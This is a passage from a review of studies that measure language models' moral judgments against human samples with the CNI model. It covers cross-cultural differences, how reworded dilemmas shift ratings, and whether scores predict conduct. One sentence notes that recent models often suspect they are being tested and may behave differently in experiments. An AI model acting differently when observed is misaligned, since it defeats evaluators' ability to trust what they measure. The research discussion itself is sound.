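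An average *N* across 12 scenarios could mislead in the same way, because it could look human even if the model had no stable preference. All five models had to answer without reasoning first, so the result doesn't show how models do at their best, and the order of options affects people too. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported more favorable results from a test of 39 models. It found that every provider had at least one model whose moral choices were consistent enough to fit a single set of preferences.

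### Which people the model is compared with

Even a perfectly invariant test would not give a single human score, because groups of people differ. Two studies compared countries using the CNI model. In one, Japanese online workers had a higher *I* and a lower *C* than American ones, with no reliable difference in *N*. The other also found a higher *I* in Japan than in the United States or China, but the Americans had a higher *N* than both other groups, and *C* did not differ reliably. A model about as reluctant to act as Japanese respondents could therefore seem unusually reluctant when compared with Americans. The results for *C* and *N* may differ between the studies because of who took part, since the second study compared Chinese students with online workers from the other two countries.

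Gender makes a larger difference. In the data that Gawronski and Ng pooled, women had a higher *N* than men (a correlation of .50) and a higher *I* (.27), but *C* did not differ reliably. The correlation for *N* is uncertain (95% interval .12 to .76) and probably exaggerates how much individual women and men differ. The pooled effect sizes rely on standard errors, which leave out most of the variation between people within a group when a study fits the CNI model to the whole group's answers.

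Asking people what they would do, instead of what is acceptable, lowers *N* (*r* = −.15) and raises *I* (*r* = .22). In a trolley-type dilemma, these changes have opposite effects on how often people accept a sacrifice, so two groups can do so equally often and still have different profiles.

#### How the choice of sample can reverse a finding

Wu and Deng's Qwen-1.5-14B (*N* = 0.50) and Llama3-8B (*N* = 0.61) looked more sensitive to norms than the people in the original American studies. A better match comes from *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, in which Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) gave people the extended set of 48 dilemmas and asked whether each act was acceptable, as Wu and Deng did with the models. They told some participants to trust their gut reactions and others to think about reasons that would justify their answers. In the third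 experiment, another group thought about their intuitions.

| Participants | Instruction | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American online workers | Gut reaction | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | Think about reasons | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| American students | Gut reaction | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | Think about reasons | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| British online workers | Gut reaction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
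| | Think about intuitions | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | Think about reasons | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Qwen is now more norm-sensitive than the two groups of American online workers and less norm-sensitive than the other five groups. Llama scores well above the American online workers, level with the British participants who relied on intuition, and below those who thought about reasons. From the same model answers, a researcher could report that either model is more or less norm-sensitive than people, depending on the comparison group.

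Other conclusions do not depend on which human group in the table the models are compared with. DeepSeek-R1's *N* of 0.21 is lower than that of any group, and none of the three models has a *C* above 0.05, while the lowest human *C* is 0.19. These gaps are still uncertain because there are only 12 scenarios.

The table cannot show why the groups differ. Women made up 43% of the American online workers and 68% of the students, which would explain some of the gap in *N*. Careless reading may explain more of it. When both the norm and the outcome counted against an act, American online workers who relied on intuition accepted it 26% of the time, compared with 15% for the students and 13% for the British workers.

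### Familiar dilemmas and small changes in wording

The trolley cases, the CNI dilemmas and the Oxford statements have appeared in many publications, so they are probably in models' training data, often next to the usual human answers or a philosopher's verdict. A model may therefore repeat an answer from its training data, while people who first meet a dilemma in a survey have no such answer to repeat. The same item could then measure judgment in people but recall in the model.

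Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 of the scenarios on which a GPT-3.5 model had closely matched people in 2023. They changed the scenarios' meaning by altering a few words, and sometimes a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models from 2025 or earlier rated both versions ten times, after seeing examples of rated scenarios. The table shows five of the changes.

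| Act | Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release convicts | wrongfully → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps in the neighborhood | for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Driving out of one's way for a friend | an hour → a second | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |
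| Helping a man in a wheelchair | across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original scenarios. Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings much more than the models', and agreement fell.

| Respondents | Average change in rating | Correlation with people: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
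| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .99 | .61 |

Centaur did no better here than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was built from, despite being trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments. Its developers had presented it as able to simulate human behavior in any experiment that can be put into words. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

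Dillion, Liu and colleagues, who defend the use of simulated participants, attributed much of the models' additional error to confusing new scenarios. The published ratings partly support this. People's ratings varied more on the reworded scenarios, with an average standard deviation of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 on the originals. People even gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them probably misread it as the familiar sentence, as the models seem to have done. But confusion is a poor explanation for the ratings of the scenario about convicts. Its reworded sentence is clear, and people's average rating fell by almost four points while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed.

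The other reply is that Centaur predicted people's behavior well on new tasks in a larger study. Both results can be true, because a new task may not include text that resembles a familiar scenario but means the opposite. Simulating people also requires more of a model than comparing it with them does. A model that differs from people on reworded scenarios is a poor substitute for them, but the difference is a legitimate finding if the model understood the text.

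That condition is a problem for CNI scores, because the two versions of a dilemma that determine *C* differ only slightly, for example in the few words that make the hospital's virus deadly or merely unpleasant. A model that fails to detect small changes in a familiar text will get a *C* near zero, even if it would give the deaths great weight when it did detect them. The versions that determine *N* differ by whole sentences and end in a different question, so the change is easier to detect. This may be why Qwen and Llama had a *C* of about zero but a substantial *N*.

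While some models can respond too little to small changes in wording, others can respond too much. When Sauter and Schirmer added that the victims of a controversial social media user suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety", some GPT-4 and Claude models completely reversed their choice on whether to ban the user. New scenarios with a question that checks whether the respondent noticed who gets hurt would help show whether a model overlooked the harm or noticed it but gave it less weight.

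### From judgment to conduct

A moral score is more useful if it predicts behavior. There is some evidence that it does in people, since those with a higher *N* cheated less when they could lie for money. For models, the closest evidence is about taboo acts rather than sacrificial dilemmas.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presents GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 with harmless acts that most people condemn. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people typically do. As with people, their judgments of wrongness depended on how bothersome an act seemed, not on how much harm it did. In a further experiment, GPT-5 worked as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the acts but then often helped users who asked for help with them. It always refused when a user stated a malicious purpose.

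The refusals show that GPT-5's judgment could restrain its conduct when someone might get hurt. It is also not clearly inconsistent to help with a harmless act that one disapproves of, as librarians and pharmacists sometimes do. To show that models are less consistent than people, a study would need to put people in the same role and give them the same requests. Still, a model's score may not predict what it will do, because GPT-5 did not always decline to help with acts it judged wrong. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in an experiment than with ordinary users.

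### Whether the scores describe minds or answers

The names "sensitivity to consequences" and "sensitivity to moral norms" suggest someone who notices the victims, cares about them and weighs one consideration against another. Critics object that models may do none of this. Wasson and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the next token doesn't require it to weigh values. In people, sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) is related to feelings. It is higher in those with more empathic concern, it rose after students wrote about something that made them feel guilty, and it fell while students listened to happy music.

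Gawronski and Ng, writing about people, insist that the three parameters capture patterns in answers, not the mental processes behind them, so anything that can answer the dilemmas, including a language model, can show these patterns. Even among people, a shared score doesn't guarantee a shared process. Guilt raises *N*, but so did telling participants to think about their reasons, in all three experiments by Ng and colleagues, and not merely because those participants took longer.

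The descriptive reading is sound, but it covers only the 48 answers. In people, the stability of the scores and the cheating experiments support generalizing to other situations. Researchers have to establish that support again for models, and probably for each new generation of them.

Defenders of the comparison can still conclude that a given model, with a given prompt, changed its answers more or less than a particular group of people did when the norm or the outcome changed. This is enough to detect whether a new version of the model has become more willing to accept harm in these dilemmas, but not to conclude that the model respects norms or would follow them elsewhere.

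Equal scores may not reveal equal concern in people and models. The pattern in a model's answers still matters even if a different mechanism produces it, because a user who receives advice that ignores the outcome is worse off whether or not the model weighed anything. When a test designed for people fails on models, that doesn't show that models have no stable dispositions. Meyer and colleagues, whose results are the most damaging to such tests, explicitly warn against that conclusion and suggest that models may need tests designed for them.
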